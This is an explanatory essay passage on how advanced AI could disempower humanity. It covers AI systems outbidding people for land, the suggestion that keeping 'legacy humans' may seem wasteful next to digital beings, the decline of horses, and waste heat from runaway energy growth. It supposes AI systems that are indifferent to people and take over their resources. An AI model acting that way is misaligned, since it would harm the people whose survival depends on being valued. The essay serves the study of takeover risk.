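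People could survive on a small share of economic output. If AI made the world economy 100 times as big, 1 percent of its output would give everyone today's average income. Supporting a million people at that income would take about 0.0001 percent. A single powerful owner, government or AI that cared about humans could pay for that, so extinction would require every powerful party to be indifferent, hostile or unable to protect people from the others.

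Land is harder to share. Farms and pasture take up about 0.6 hectares for each person alive. Solar panels on that area might supply an average of 50 kilowatts, about 500 times the energy in that person's food. AI systems that valued electricity could therefore offer far more for the land than people could earn by farming it. People would keep it only if the AI systems respected their legal rights to it or wanted them to have it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud suggests that keeping "legacy humans" may come to look irresponsible, because the same resources could run millions of digital beings that seemed more sympathetic and morally better.

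Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and around 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. Horses did not die out, because many people like them and can afford to keep them. Unlike humans, horses never had votes, property or any understanding of what was happening. But their survival depended entirely on whether the owners of the new machines were fond of them, and nobody knows how to ensure that AI systems would value people in the same way.

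An economy run without regard for people could also make the Earth uninhabitable by accident. If world energy use grew by 10 percent a year, it would be 400 times as high after about 63 years. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet, the waste heat alone would be about 16 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By the rough rule used for greenhouse gases, that would warm the planet by about 12°C, enough to make most places where people now live dangerously hot at times. Growth might stop much earlier, or the industry might move into space. The AI systems would also have reasons to limit the heat, because computers need cooling, but the temperature that suited them might be too high for people.
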